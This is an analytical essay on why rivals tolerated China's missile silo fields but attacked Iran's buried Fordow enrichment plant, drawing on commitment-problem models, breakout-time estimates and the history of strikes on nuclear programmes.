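In 2021 the Federation of American Scientists and other private groups revealed that China was building three large fields of missile silos in its northern deserts. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin, spaced about three kilometres apart and beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. It estimates that China has about 620 nuclear warheads. The Pentagon's December 2025 report put the stockpile in the low 600s through 2024 and projected more than 1,000 by 2030.

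The most reassuring reading is that China is doing what the United States did in the 1960s. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, and a white paper in late 2025 repeated that it keeps its forces at the minimum level its security requires, though it has never said what that level is. It already has missiles on trucks and submarines, but it may doubt that these can stay hidden. Long and Green's *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015) argues that the United States became much better at tracking Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than most analysts realised. Silos are easy to find but take many warheads to destroy. An attacker using two warheads per silo would need 640 for the three fields.

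The Pentagon thinks China wants to be able to launch on warning, also called an "early warning counterstrike". In its 2025 report, quoted in Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025), it judged that the missiles in the new silos were "very likely intended to support" this. As support for that judgement, Erickson (2025) notes that Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a missile within about 90 seconds of launch, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* adds that China test-launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession in December 2024.

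Launching on warning is still retaliation, but it gives up the extra time a silo provides. Kristensen and colleagues don't think the evidence shows that China has formally adopted this policy. China may just want the option to launch quickly. They also point out that the United States and Russia keep silo-based missiles ready to launch before an attack arrives, and that both call this stabilising.

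Some American officials see China's new silos as a bid to match or surpass the United States, and a larger force could help China coerce its neighbours with the threat of nuclear war. The evidence that China is preparing a disarming first strike is weak. If every new silo in the three fields held a single-warhead missile, they would carry 320 warheads, too few to target every American land-based missile, and the American submarines would remain. Even the 1,500 warheads that the Pentagon once projected China would have in 2035 would be less than half the current American stockpile. The Pentagon has said that China appears to be considering silos for the DF-41, which may carry up to three warheads. Filling the fields with DF-41s would be a much more worrying sign.

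The United States can count the silos but can't confidently count the missiles in them. The Pentagon said in its 2024 report that China had loaded "at least some" of the silos, and in its 2025 report that China had loaded more than 100. Kristensen and colleagues searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading, though China could have done it unobserved. A partly filled field works somewhat like Carter's shelters, because an attacker has to aim at the empty silos too. But China has offered no viewing ports and has barely acknowledged that the fields exist. Ali (2025) reports in *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields* that the Pentagon, in a draft of its report, found that China had no desire for arms control talks. American planners therefore have a reason to prepare for 320 missiles, even if China has loaded fewer.

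China's silo fields look most like an attempt to secure retaliation, perhaps with launch on warning as a backup, but they haven't reassured Washington much. In the Cold War cases, protection was most reassuring when it guarded an ability to retaliate, when the other side could count what it protected, and when it didn't shield its owner from retaliation. China's silos seem to meet the first condition, only partly meet the second, and clearly meet the third, since hardening a silo doesn't protect cities.

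## What a buried enrichment plant protects

A silo works if its missile can still fly after an attack. Burying an enrichment plant protects a production process rather than a weapon, and the centrifuges have to keep spinning for days, months or years to make enough material to matter. Rivals judge such a plant by how much it could produce before they stopped it. That depends on how fast the plant enriches uranium and how long they would need to notice a rush to build a bomb, decide what to do and destroy the plant.

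### From a year's warning to less than a week

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), the limits were meant to ensure that, for at least ten years, Iran would need at least one year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in its declared plants. President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019. In March 2022 a State Department official said Iran would need as little as one week. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, put the time at "probably less than one week".

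Iran had more and better centrifuges by then, and it also had a stock of uranium already enriched to 60 per cent. Most of the work in enrichment is removing unwanted uranium-238, and at 60 per cent nearly all of that uranium-238 is gone.

The estimates of "less than a week" count only the time Iran would need to make the uranium for a bomb, not the time to build the weapon. In 2022 American officials thought the remaining steps would take about a year, although General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, told Congress in 2023 that Iran could build a weapon in several months. The estimates also assume that Iran would use its declared plants, but the US government had thought it more likely to use a secret one. With such a short breakout time, Iran could move the uranium for a bomb out of a known plant within days and do the rest of the work at an undiscovered site.

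Suppose Iran's rivals need four weeks to notice that it is rushing to enrich uranium for a bomb, agree on what they have seen and bomb the plant. If the plant needs a year to make enough uranium for one bomb, it will be about a thirteenth of the way there when the bombers arrive. If it needs a week, it will have finished three weeks before the attack. Burying the plant slows the rivals without speeding up the centrifuges, since the rivals then need heavier bombs or repeated attacks. If their bombs can't reach the centrifuges at all, they may never stop them by force.

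### Iran's reasons for building Fordow

Israel had already destroyed two exposed nuclear sites from the air, Iraq's above-ground Osirak reactor in 1981 and a reactor in Syria in 2007. Neither had started operating. CSIS points out that Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister in 1981, justified the timing of the Osirak raid by arguing that an attack on a working reactor would have caused contamination. So even an exposed site could give an attacker a deadline, though at Osirak the deadline was set by the reactor's start-up date.

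Iran explained Fordow in similar terms. Its letters appear in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), a report by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. Iran wrote that, as threats of military attack grew, it had prepared protected "contingency centers" for various organisations. It said the enrichment plant at Natanz was among the threatened targets, so its atomic energy organisation had asked for one of the centres to keep enrichment going if there was an attack.

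This is believable, since Israel and the United States did eventually bomb Natanz. But it wasn't very reassuring, because Iran was describing a plant that would go on enriching uranium while its enemies tried to stop it, which is what they feared. Iran could have written the same letter whether it wanted a bomb or only reactor fuel.

The secrecy made it harder to believe Iran. Its first letter about the plant was dated 21 September 2009. Four days later President Obama, with the leaders of Britain and France, announced that Iran had been secretly building it for several years. Iran had agreed in 2003 to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. It stopped doing so in March 2007, but the IAEA held that Iran could not drop the rule on its own.

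Iran said it began building the plant in the second half of 2007. Satellite images showed building work at the site between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments told the IAEA that design work had begun in 2006. The older tunnels may well have had another purpose at first, as Iran's account implies. Even by Iran's own dates, it declared the plant about two years late. The IAEA said the late declaration reduced its confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants.

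In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), American officials argued that Natanz was an unattractive place to make a bomb. Inspectors would notice any attempt to produce weapons-grade uranium there, and if Iran expelled them, everyone would assume the worst. The obvious alternative was a secret second plant, so American intelligence had spent years looking for one. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, which the officials thought too few for commercial fuel but enough for a bomb or two a year.

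In 2009 US officials seem to have worried more about the plant's secrecy than its depth. In the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), Obama discussed the plant's concealment, its size and the rules Iran had broken, but never mentioned that it was underground. An official at the briefing called the disclosure a victory because he expected that Iran would have to let inspectors in. Iran did so a month later, and the inspectors examined every part of the plant and found that no centrifuges had been installed yet.

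### Barak's "zone of immunity"

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister, was much less reassured by inspections, because a warning is useful only if someone can still act on it. On CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* in November 2011, he said it would take "probably three quarters, before no one can do anything practically about it". This was his estimate of when an attack would stop working, and he said Iran would not have a nuclear device within a year. The Iranians, he said, were "entering into what I call a zone of immunity" by spreading their programme over more sites and building in more spare capacity.

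In a later interview, quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Barak said that Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not yet ordered a bomb. Barak said Khamenei first wanted more uranium, centrifuges and sites, and better protection, until he reached a point "beyond which Israel might not be technically capable of launching a surgical operation".

On this argument, Israel could take no comfort from Iran not having decided to build a bomb. Iran could build up a protected capability without ever giving proof that it wanted one, and once the protection was good enough, it could decide whenever it liked. A rival that waited for proof would get it too late to act on it. According to The Jerusalem Post, Barak made this point at a conference in February 2012, warning those who said "later" that "later is too late".

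Silos gave both superpowers more time to think in a crisis, whereas Fordow, if Barak was right, gave Iran more time and Israel less.

In *What is the zone of immunity?*, a 2012 article for the British defence institute RUSI, Shashank Joshi asked what an attack would have to achieve. If it had to end the programme, Iran was already immune, since the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff expected an Israeli attack to delay the programme but probably not destroy it. If a delay was enough, Barak needed to say how long a delay. Joshi also found almost no evidence that Iran was making Fordow any stronger, but between May and August 2012 Iran had doubled the number of centrifuges installed there, though it wasn't necessarily using the new ones.

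Extra centrifuges and uranium could make Iran more immune because more of them might survive a partly successful attack, or because Iran might finish a dash before anyone caught it. Joshi doubted the first argument because an attacker would probably want to be able to destroy almost everything in the plant before taking the risk. He doubted the second because a dash would take months, while inspectors could arrive with two hours' notice. He concluded that the zone of immunity was mainly a rhetorical device, useful for persuading Israel's allies to tighten sanctions.

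His criticism was strong in 2012, but part of it depended on Iran needing months to break out. He accepted that Iran would be entering the zone if it could break out faster than its rivals could detect the attempt and respond. By 2025 the estimated breakout time was less than a week, which made Barak's argument much stronger than when he first made it.

### Why Israel and the United States had different deadlines

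A plant can be immune to one attacker but not to another. Barak said in November 2011 that soon "no one" would be able to act, but in the later interview he spoke only of Israel. CSIS's *Options for Targeting Iran's Fordow Nuclear Facility*, written shortly before the American attack in June 2025, puts the plant about 80 metres down, a little shallower than the usual figure of 300 feet (about 90 metres). The two Israeli penetrating bombs it considers, the GBU-28 and BLU-109, could not reach that deep. They could hit entrances and shallow ventilation shafts, which might close the plant temporarily. The United States had the much heavier GBU-57 and the B-2 bombers to carry it.

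*Restraining an Ally*, a 2018 study based partly on interviews with former officials, shows how this difference divided the two countries. It quotes Leon Panetta, the American defence secretary, as telling Barak that Israel could give the Iranians only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch". Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke of an American clock and an Israeli clock. For Israel, Iran would cross the threshold when it could break out from a programme that Israel could no longer destroy, whereas Obama's threshold was the breakout itself. The United States could wait until it saw Iran breaking out and still expect to be able to bomb the plant. After Fordow became too strong for Israel's bombs, Israel could wait only if it trusted the United States to act on its behalf.

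Neither government liked this. Israel was reluctant to let an ally decide how to deal with what it saw as a threat to its existence, and the Americans feared Israel would start a war and leave them to finish it. Barak later recalled that in the summer of 2012 someone close to Netanyahu sounded him out about attacking Iran two weeks before the American election, when Obama would feel unable to object. The American ambassador at the time thought Israel could have attacked with no more than an hour or two's notice.

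The study argues that Israel created a war scare to win a firmer American commitment to stop Iran. If so, Barak's public warnings are imperfect evidence of what he believed, because he had a reason to make the deadline sound close. According to The Washington Institute, an American think tank, many in the Obama administration thought the zone of immunity was too narrow an idea, because it covered only one part of Iran's programme and one way of stopping it. Neither Israel nor the United States attacked Iran in 2012, and the United States and its allies turned to heavier sanctions and then negotiation.

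### Emptying Fordow and filling it again

The 2015 deal removed the uranium from Fordow but left the tunnels in place. Iran agreed to keep no nuclear material there and to do no enrichment there for 15 years, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supported the deal. It also agreed to cut its installed centrifuges by two-thirds and to enrich only to 3.67 per cent. This reduced the danger while the deal lasted, but Iran could put the plant back to work much faster than it could have dug a new one.

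Iran did so in late 2019, after the United States had left the deal. In February 2021 it also stopped the extra monitoring the deal required, although ordinary inspections continued. Joshi had warned in 2012 that if Iran's breakout time became very short, even a slight loss of visibility could trigger preventive attacks. By early 2025 Iran's breakout time was about a week, inspectors had less visibility into its programme, and it had a working plant too deep for Israel to destroy.

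American intelligence publicly assessed in 2025 that Iran was not building a bomb and that Khamenei had not restarted the weapons programme he suspended in 2003.

### What the bombs did in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025 but couldn't destroy the buried enrichment plant at Fordow, and the United States joined the attack on 21 June. According to CSIS, the United States dropped 12 GBU-57s, its heaviest conventional bombs, on the plant. CSIS had estimated before the attack that the United States had about 20 of them. If that estimate is right, the United States used more than half of its stock on Fordow.

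The effect of the strikes is still disputed. According to Fortune (2025), the DIA's early assessment was that the bombs had collapsed the entrance and damaged infrastructure but had not destroyed the underground part of the plant. The DIA thought Iran's centrifuges were largely intact, and that Iran had moved some of its highly enriched uranium before the attack. The White House called this "flat-out wrong". The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, June 25, 2025* (2025) cites an American nuclear weapons expert who thought the strikes had probably destroyed about 20,000 centrifuges at Natanz and Fordow. America's 2025 National Security Strategy later claimed that the strikes had "significantly degraded" Iran's nuclear programme, while its 2026 National Defense Strategy claimed that they had "obliterated" it.

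Some of these claims may be compatible. Centrifuges are delicate and can fail even if the rock above them holds. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said after the first Israeli strikes that losing power would have made the machines at Natanz spin out of control. A deep plant still depends on electricity, ventilation and entrances that an attacker may be able to reach. By November 2026, Murphy (2026) had reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

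Yet the attack seems to have set Iran's path to a weapon back by only about three months. *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (Slattery, Landay and Banco, 2026) reports that American agencies estimated Iran would need nine months to build a weapon before the strikes and one year afterwards. Such a short delay makes sense if the uranium survived, because destroying centrifuges doesn't undo the enrichment already done. Uranium at 60 per cent has already had nearly all the enrichment a weapon requires, and its owner can move and hide it. Finishing the job would take far fewer centrifuges than starting again from natural uranium.

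### The 2026 war and the missing uranium

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. President Trump listed preventing an Iranian nuclear weapon among his aims, but the bombing concentrated on conventional forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran's Missile and Nuclear Programs* (2026), the effect on Iran's nuclear sites is unclear. In the first week, the IAEA saw damage at the entrances to Natanz in satellite images, but none to facilities containing nuclear material. Slattery and colleagues report that American intelligence left its estimate at one year. A temporary ceasefire followed in April, and in June Iran reaffirmed in a memorandum with the United States that it would not develop nuclear weapons. Fighting continued at a lower level into the autumn.

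The uranium may now be out of reach. Eric Brewer, who once led American intelligence assessments of Iran's programme, says in Ynet's *Despite war, Iran could still build nuclear weapon within a year* that the uranium is probably in deep sites that American bombs can't penetrate. The Arms Control Association thinks most of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent is buried in tunnels at Isfahan. American officials have considered sending troops to fetch it. CSIS reports that Grossi, who has visited Fordow, said the site may have further facilities up to half a mile underground.

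Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing started first. Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel network. The IAEA doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

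As of late November 2026, Iran had not let inspectors into any of the sites bombed in June 2025. In the previous quarter, inspectors had inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. Iran's stated reasons for refusing access are security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

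The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent on the day the bombing began, but the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium was under the rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it. American and Iranian officials have said this year that Iran has not resumed enrichment, but no inspector has been able to confirm this.

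### Did burial protect the programme or invite the attack?

Burial gave Fordow some protection. Israel could not destroy the plant by itself, and the halls may have survived the heaviest conventional attack the United States could make. Depth may also have delayed the attack. Israel threatened to bomb Iran in 2012 and waited until 2025, but American pressure, sanctions and the 2015 deal could each explain much of the wait.

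*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) concludes that Iran's ability to build a nuclear weapon quickly failed to deter major attacks by Israel and later the United States, and that from 2023 to 2025 greater nuclear capability coincided with less security. This evidence doesn't isolate the effect of burial, though. Israel had also bombed the reactors in Iraq and Syria, so leaving Fordow's centrifuges in the open would hardly have made them safe.

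Burial can give an attacker a reason to strike before the protection is complete, as Barak's warnings show. It explains the 2025 attack less well, because by then Fordow had been too deep for Israel's bombs for more than a decade. The stock of 60 per cent uranium and the breakout time had changed much more recently. The wider war between Israel and Iran's allies since 2023 had also changed the situation, so the nuclear programme alone does not explain the timing.

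Barak expected Iran to use its protection to build a bomb at a time of its choosing. That is his most important claim, and it remains untested. From 2022 at the latest, Iran could have made the uranium for a bomb within about a week, in a plant that Israel couldn't destroy, but American intelligence found no decision to do it. Khamenei may not have wanted a bomb. He may also have held back because American bombers could still reach Fordow, in which case a plant they couldn't reach would be more dangerous. The plant at Isfahan might be beyond their reach, but nobody outside Iran seems to know.

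## Which difference explains the two reactions

Barak's warning that "later is too late" would have held even if Iran's leaders had intended never to build a bomb, because they or their successors could have changed their minds. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state that will soon be stronger can't credibly promise not to use its new strength, so a rival may attack while it still can. The same reasoning applies to missile silos, so it is useful for comparing them with buried enrichment plants.

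### Why a rising state's promises are hard to believe

War is wasteful, so two rational governments should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why they sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is that no court or police force can hold a state to a bargain after its interests change.

The model in Powell (2006), *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how this can lead to war. In an example with invented numbers, two states share a steady flow of benefits, such as the income from a territory, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. The declining state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today, but only a 30 per cent chance after its rival finishes a project. If it fights today, it can expect 48 per cent of the original benefits (0.6 × 0.8). If it waits, its rival could expect 56 per cent from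 a war (0.7 × 0.8) and won't settle for less, which leaves the declining state 44 per cent. The declining state therefore does slightly better by fighting now.

Both states would do better with an even split than with a war today. The declining state would get 50 per cent instead of 48, and the rising state would get 50 instead of 32. But the rising state will be able to demand 56 once it is stronger. Both governments already know this, so the rising state's offer of a permanent even split isn't believable.

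In this model, a government that cares enough about the future attacks if

shift in the chance of winning × (1 − share destroyed by war) > share destroyed by war

If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, the chance of winning has to shift by more than 25 percentage points. If war destroys half, even a shift from certain victory to certain defeat isn't enough. A war in which both sides used large nuclear arsenals would destroy far more than half.

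The declining state in this argument fears, as Fearon puts it, the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It can fear this even if it expects no later attack and understands its rival's motives. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise after Russia had grown stronger. Fearon thinks this made Berlin more willing to risk war, but not that it caused the war by itself.

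Preemptive attacks fit the same model. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which Powell points out shifts the balance in the opponent's favour. Suppose a state's chance of winning is 20 percentage points higher than usual if it attacks first and 20 points lower if the other side does. The difference is 40 points, above the threshold of 25, so no agreement can hold. If silos cut the advantage to 5 points each way, the difference falls to 10 and agreements can hold. Hardening a silo therefore reduces a sudden shift in power, while burying an enrichment plant makes a slower shift harder to stop.

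Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the advantage of striking first, but he doesn't find that they reasoned that one side would always attack no matter what else they agreed to.

A rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by limiting its new strength. Iran did something like this under the 2015 deal. Promises alone are weaker. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and describes two difficulties that also apply to other rising powers. The penalty for breaking the promise has to outweigh what the state could gain by breaking it after the balance of power has shifted. The state's leaders, or their aims, may also have changed by then.

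### The option to wait

In Powell's example the shift in power is certain, but Iran's rivals didn't know whether Iran would ever build a bomb. A government in that position may prefer to wait and attack only if the project becomes threatening.

Suppose a state is building an enrichment plant. There is a 40 per cent chance that it will go on to make a weapon, which would do its rival 100 units of harm. Attacking the plant would do the rival 20 units of harm and has an 80 per cent chance of success.

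| What the rival does | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks now | 20 + (0.2 × 0.4 × 100) | 28 |
| Waits, and attacks only if the owner goes for a weapon | 0.4 × (20 + 0.2 × 100) | 16 |
| Waits, but burial has made a later attack useless | 0.4 × 100 | 40 |

If the rival can still attack later, waiting is better than attacking now by 12 units, because there is a 60 per cent chance that the owner never goes for a weapon and the rival avoids the 20-unit loss from attacking. If burial is about to make a later attack useless, waiting becomes the worst choice, even though the owner is no more likely to want a weapon than before. The owner may have buried the plant only because it feared being bombed, as Iran said of Fordow, but the rival's calculation is the same.

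Even imperfect protection can give the rival reason to attack now. If burial cuts the chance that a later attack succeeds from 80 to 50 per cent, the rival's expected loss is 28 whether it waits or attacks now, and any more protection makes attacking now the better choice. This can be true even if the rival thinks a weapon is unlikely. If burial would protect the plant completely, attacking now is better once the chance that the owner will go for a weapon is above 25 per cent.

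These numbers make attacking look more effective than it has recently been, because they count a successful attack as final. The June 2025 strikes seem to have gained only about three months. If a rival had to attack twice to stop the project, the attacks alone would account for 40, and any remaining chance of failure would make attacking worse than accepting the risk of a protected plant. An attack can also encourage the protection it was meant to prevent, since, as a Belfer Center policy brief warns, it can drive a weapons programme underground. The example explains why a government might feel that it has a deadline, but it doesn't show that attacking before then is wise.

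### The same calculation for a silo

Now suppose the owner has nuclear missiles and is moving them into silos. The missiles could already reach the rival, so the silos add very little to the threat, say 1 unit. Attacking the silos would do the rival at least 1,000 units of harm, because some missiles would survive and the owner would fire them at the rival's cities. The rival should leave the silos alone whether or not it could attack them later. Here too it loses the option to wait and attack later, but it would not have used that option.

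The silo adds less to the threat than the plant does, and attacking it would bring the attacker a far greater loss. Either difference would be enough to prevent an attack. If the enrichment plant's owner had a nuclear force that could survive an attack, the rival would also lose 1,000 by attacking the plant, so it would accept the loss of 100 instead. If the owner couldn't hit back but was only burying a grain store, the rival would lose little by attacking but would have no reason to. A rival is under pressure to attack only if the project threatens a large loss and attacking would bring a smaller one.

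Comparing the Minuteman silos with Fordow can't show which of the two differences matters more, because both are present. Some less clear-cut cases help to separate them.

| Case | What the owner was building or protecting | Could it already retaliate with nuclear weapons? | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reactors at Krasnoyarsk-26, from 1958 | Plutonium production inside a mountain | Yes | No attack |
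| China's nuclear programme, early 1960s | A first bomb, mostly in exposed plants | No | The United States studied an attack but didn't make one |
| First Soviet silos, early 1960s | Long-range missiles | Partly | No attack, but Americans disagreed about whether to welcome them |
| China's 816 plant, from the 1960s to 1984 | Plutonium production in tunnels, never finished | At first, only weakly | The Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear sites in 1969 |
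| Iran's underground missile bases | Conventional missiles | No | Israel bombed several in June 2025 |

### Retaliation or production

Krasnoyarsk-26 doesn't fit well with the usual explanation, that rivals welcome protection for retaliatory forces but fear it for production sites. The Soviet Union put three plutonium reactors inside a mountain there, beside the Yenisei river in Siberia, and the first started up in 1958. The reactors made plutonium for bombs at a secret site at least as well protected as Fordow, and the United States never attacked them.

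Americans feared the Soviet programme. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some members of the American elite called for preventive strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s. But by 1958 the Soviet Union had hundreds of nuclear weapons. Bombing the reactors would have risked a nuclear war to slow the growth of an arsenal that was already very dangerous.

China's 816 plant, dug into a mountain near Fuling in the south-west, is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. China had already tested a bomb in 1964, so the plant would have added to an existing arsenal. But China kept the plant secret and abandoned it in 1984, before it had made any plutonium, so rivals had little to react to.

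Iran's missile bases show that protecting a country's means of retaliation does not in itself reassure its rivals. Iran keeps ballistic missiles, its main means of hitting back at Israel, in tunnels under its mountains, and Israel bombed several of those tunnels in June 2025.

The enrichment example suggests why. Suppose Iran's missiles raise the rival's loss from an attack on the enrichment plant from 20 to 35. The rival's total loss from attacking now is then 43, slightly more than the 40 it expects to lose by leaving a fully protected plant alone. Because the missiles protect the plant even from a distance, a rival that wants to keep the option of bombing it has a reason to object to the missile bases, and a rival that has decided to bomb it has a reason to hit the bases early. Iran could also fire the missiles first, and might use them with conventional warheads in a war in which nobody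 would use a nuclear weapon.

Protecting a state's ability to retaliate reassures a rival that mainly fears being attacked in a panic, but is unwelcome to one that wants to be able to attack. McNamara and his critics on the right disagreed along these lines over Soviet silos in 1962. The idea that protecting retaliation reassures rivals while protecting production alarms them is a fair rule of thumb for two states that can already destroy each other, but is of little use in other cases.

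### A coming shift in power

A nuclear programme can cause alarm without being buried, as China's did in the early 1960s. Its main plants were exposed to air attack, but President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb, and the coming shift in power was enough for him to seriously consider using force. Fuhrmann reports that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs into the mainland.

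It wasn't enough to cause an attack, because officials in Washington thought the military risks were too high. Some also doubted that the bomb would change much. In 1964 Robert Johnson, of the State Department's policy planning staff, concluded that a Chinese nuclear capability wouldn't justify great political damage or high military risks. In the terms of the example, he thought the loss was well below 100 and the cost of an attack well above 20. China tested its bomb that October.

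Waiting should also have been easier for the United States because the plants were exposed and it could have attacked them later. But it would largely have lost that option once China had a few bombs, even if every plant stayed above ground. A state can take away a rival's option to attack later by finishing the weapon as well as by burying its plants.

The first Soviet silos show that protection can itself shift power, since they reduced the leverage the United States had over missiles in the open. If American leaders had been confident of disarming the Soviet Union with little harm to the United States, they would have faced a deadline for attacking because of those silos, much like the one Barak saw at Fordow.

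They weren't confident, because they expected even a small surviving Soviet force to do terrible damage. The silos removed an option that was already nearly worthless, which made it easier for McNamara to welcome them. A weaker state shouldn't count on the same reaction to its first silos if it has only a handful of missiles and its enemy could destroy them quickly.

The prospect of a large shift in power explains the motive to attack better than the difference between retaliation and production does. It accounts for Kennedy's interest in China, for the anger at Soviet silos, and for the fact that nobody bombs an underground grain store. But it doesn't explain why the United States left Krasnoyarsk-26 alone while the plutonium made there enlarged the Soviet arsenal.

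### Secrecy and broken promises

Iran hid Fordow for years, while American silos were easy to count from space. Secrecy matters in the example because a rival can attack later only if it notices the dash for a weapon in time. Suppose the plant isn't buried, but the rival has only a 50 per cent chance of noticing in time. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.4 × (0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 100), or 28, the same as from attacking now. If the rival has no chance of noticing, the expected loss from waiting is 40, the same as when the plant is buried too deep to reach.

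Secrecy can therefore alarm rivals as much as burial does, and a plant that is both secret and buried alarms them more than one that is only secret or only buried. But openness doesn't guarantee safety. Iraq's Osirak reactor was under IAEA safeguards when Israel bombed it in 1981, and the agency's director general called the raid an attack on the safeguards too. Inspectors can report what a plant is doing now but can't guarantee what its owner will do later, and the Israeli government didn't trust Saddam Hussein. Krasnoyarsk-26 was in a closed city, but its secrecy didn't lead to an attack because the United States wasn't waiting for a chance to bomb it.

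Iran's promise not to build a bomb explains less, because governments have considered bombing nuclear plants even when no treaty had been broken. The Non-Proliferation Treaty didn't exist when Kennedy considered attacking China, or when Egypt made plans to destroy Israel's reactor at Dimona in the crisis of 1967. India and Pakistan never joined it, yet according to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s and called it off at the last minute.

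Legal obligations may still affect how much political damage an attack does to the attacker. India held back from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared international condemnation. In 2007 President George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb Syria's reactor, partly because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would bring "severe blowback". Israel then bombed the reactor itself, and few leaders condemned it. Syria had built the reactor in secret, which probably limited the criticism, but the raid was also over quickly and many governments may have been glad to see the reactor gone. The treaty also gives inspectors access, which gives rivals some warning. These effects change the numbers in the example, but whether a country has kept or broken its promise doesn't decide the answer by itself.

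### Whether the owner can already hit back

The strongest explanation for the restraint over Krasnoyarsk-26 is that the Soviet Union could already retaliate with nuclear weapons. The ability to retaliate also explains why nobody attacked the American silos, and why the first Soviet silos caused an argument in Washington instead of a war.

Having the bomb isn't quite enough to protect a country's nuclear plants. Fuhrmann reports that the Soviet Union seriously contemplated striking Chinese nuclear facilities during the 1969 border crisis, almost five years after China's first test. China's arsenal was small, and Soviet leaders may have hoped to destroy most of it before China could use it. A nuclear force protects production plants if it would survive an attack, so a silo field could make a country's enrichment plants safer even if the plants themselves were in the open.

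The threat of conventional retaliation can also deter an attack. In 1994 the United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants. William Perry, then the defence secretary, later said the government had been prepared to risk a war to stop the programme. But North Korean artillery could hit Seoul, and the expected military losses were part of the reason the United States chose a deal instead.

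So an ability to retaliate explains why rivals hold back, and a coming shift in power explains why they want to attack. Both are needed to explain the two reactions. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, yet their buried fuel stores and command posts cause no alarm because finishing them will change little. The Soviet Union kept adding to its arsenal for decades, but no one dared to bomb its plants. Fordow could have shifted power a great deal, and Israel and the United States were eventually willing to accept Iran's retaliation. Burial mattered in this case because they risked losing the ability to destroy the plant if they waited.

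A rival may still worry about a project that is too dangerous to attack. The United States answered the growth of Soviet forces with new weapons of its own. The threat of nuclear retaliation kept it from bombing Krasnoyarsk-26, but the plutonium made there was still unwelcome.

### What the record of attacks adds

It is easy to find an expected pattern in a few chosen cases, so it helps to look at the whole record. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times after 1941 when states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Most came during wars already under way, including Allied raids on a heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iraq's repeated bombing of Iran's Bushehr power station in the 1980s and American attacks on Iraq in 1991. According to Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, only two had occurred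 in peacetime by January 2012, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria.

Two peacetime attacks are far too few for statistical analysis, so Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) built a larger data set for *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*. It covers every case they could identify between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. Serious consideration included cases where a leader or cabinet minister approved an attack that never happened, asked another country to help with one, or argued for one in private. Fuhrmann and Kreps then tested which features of the two countries made an attack, or serious consideration of one, more likely.

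Three features stood out:

- The two states had already fought each other.
- The state with the nuclear programme was highly autocratic.
- The two states had very different foreign policy interests.

All three affect how much a rival expects to lose if the programme succeeds. A shift in power gives a rival a motive to attack only if the rival expects the new power to be used against it. Nobody in Washington thought of bombing British nuclear plants in the early 1950s, although Britain was about to get the bomb.

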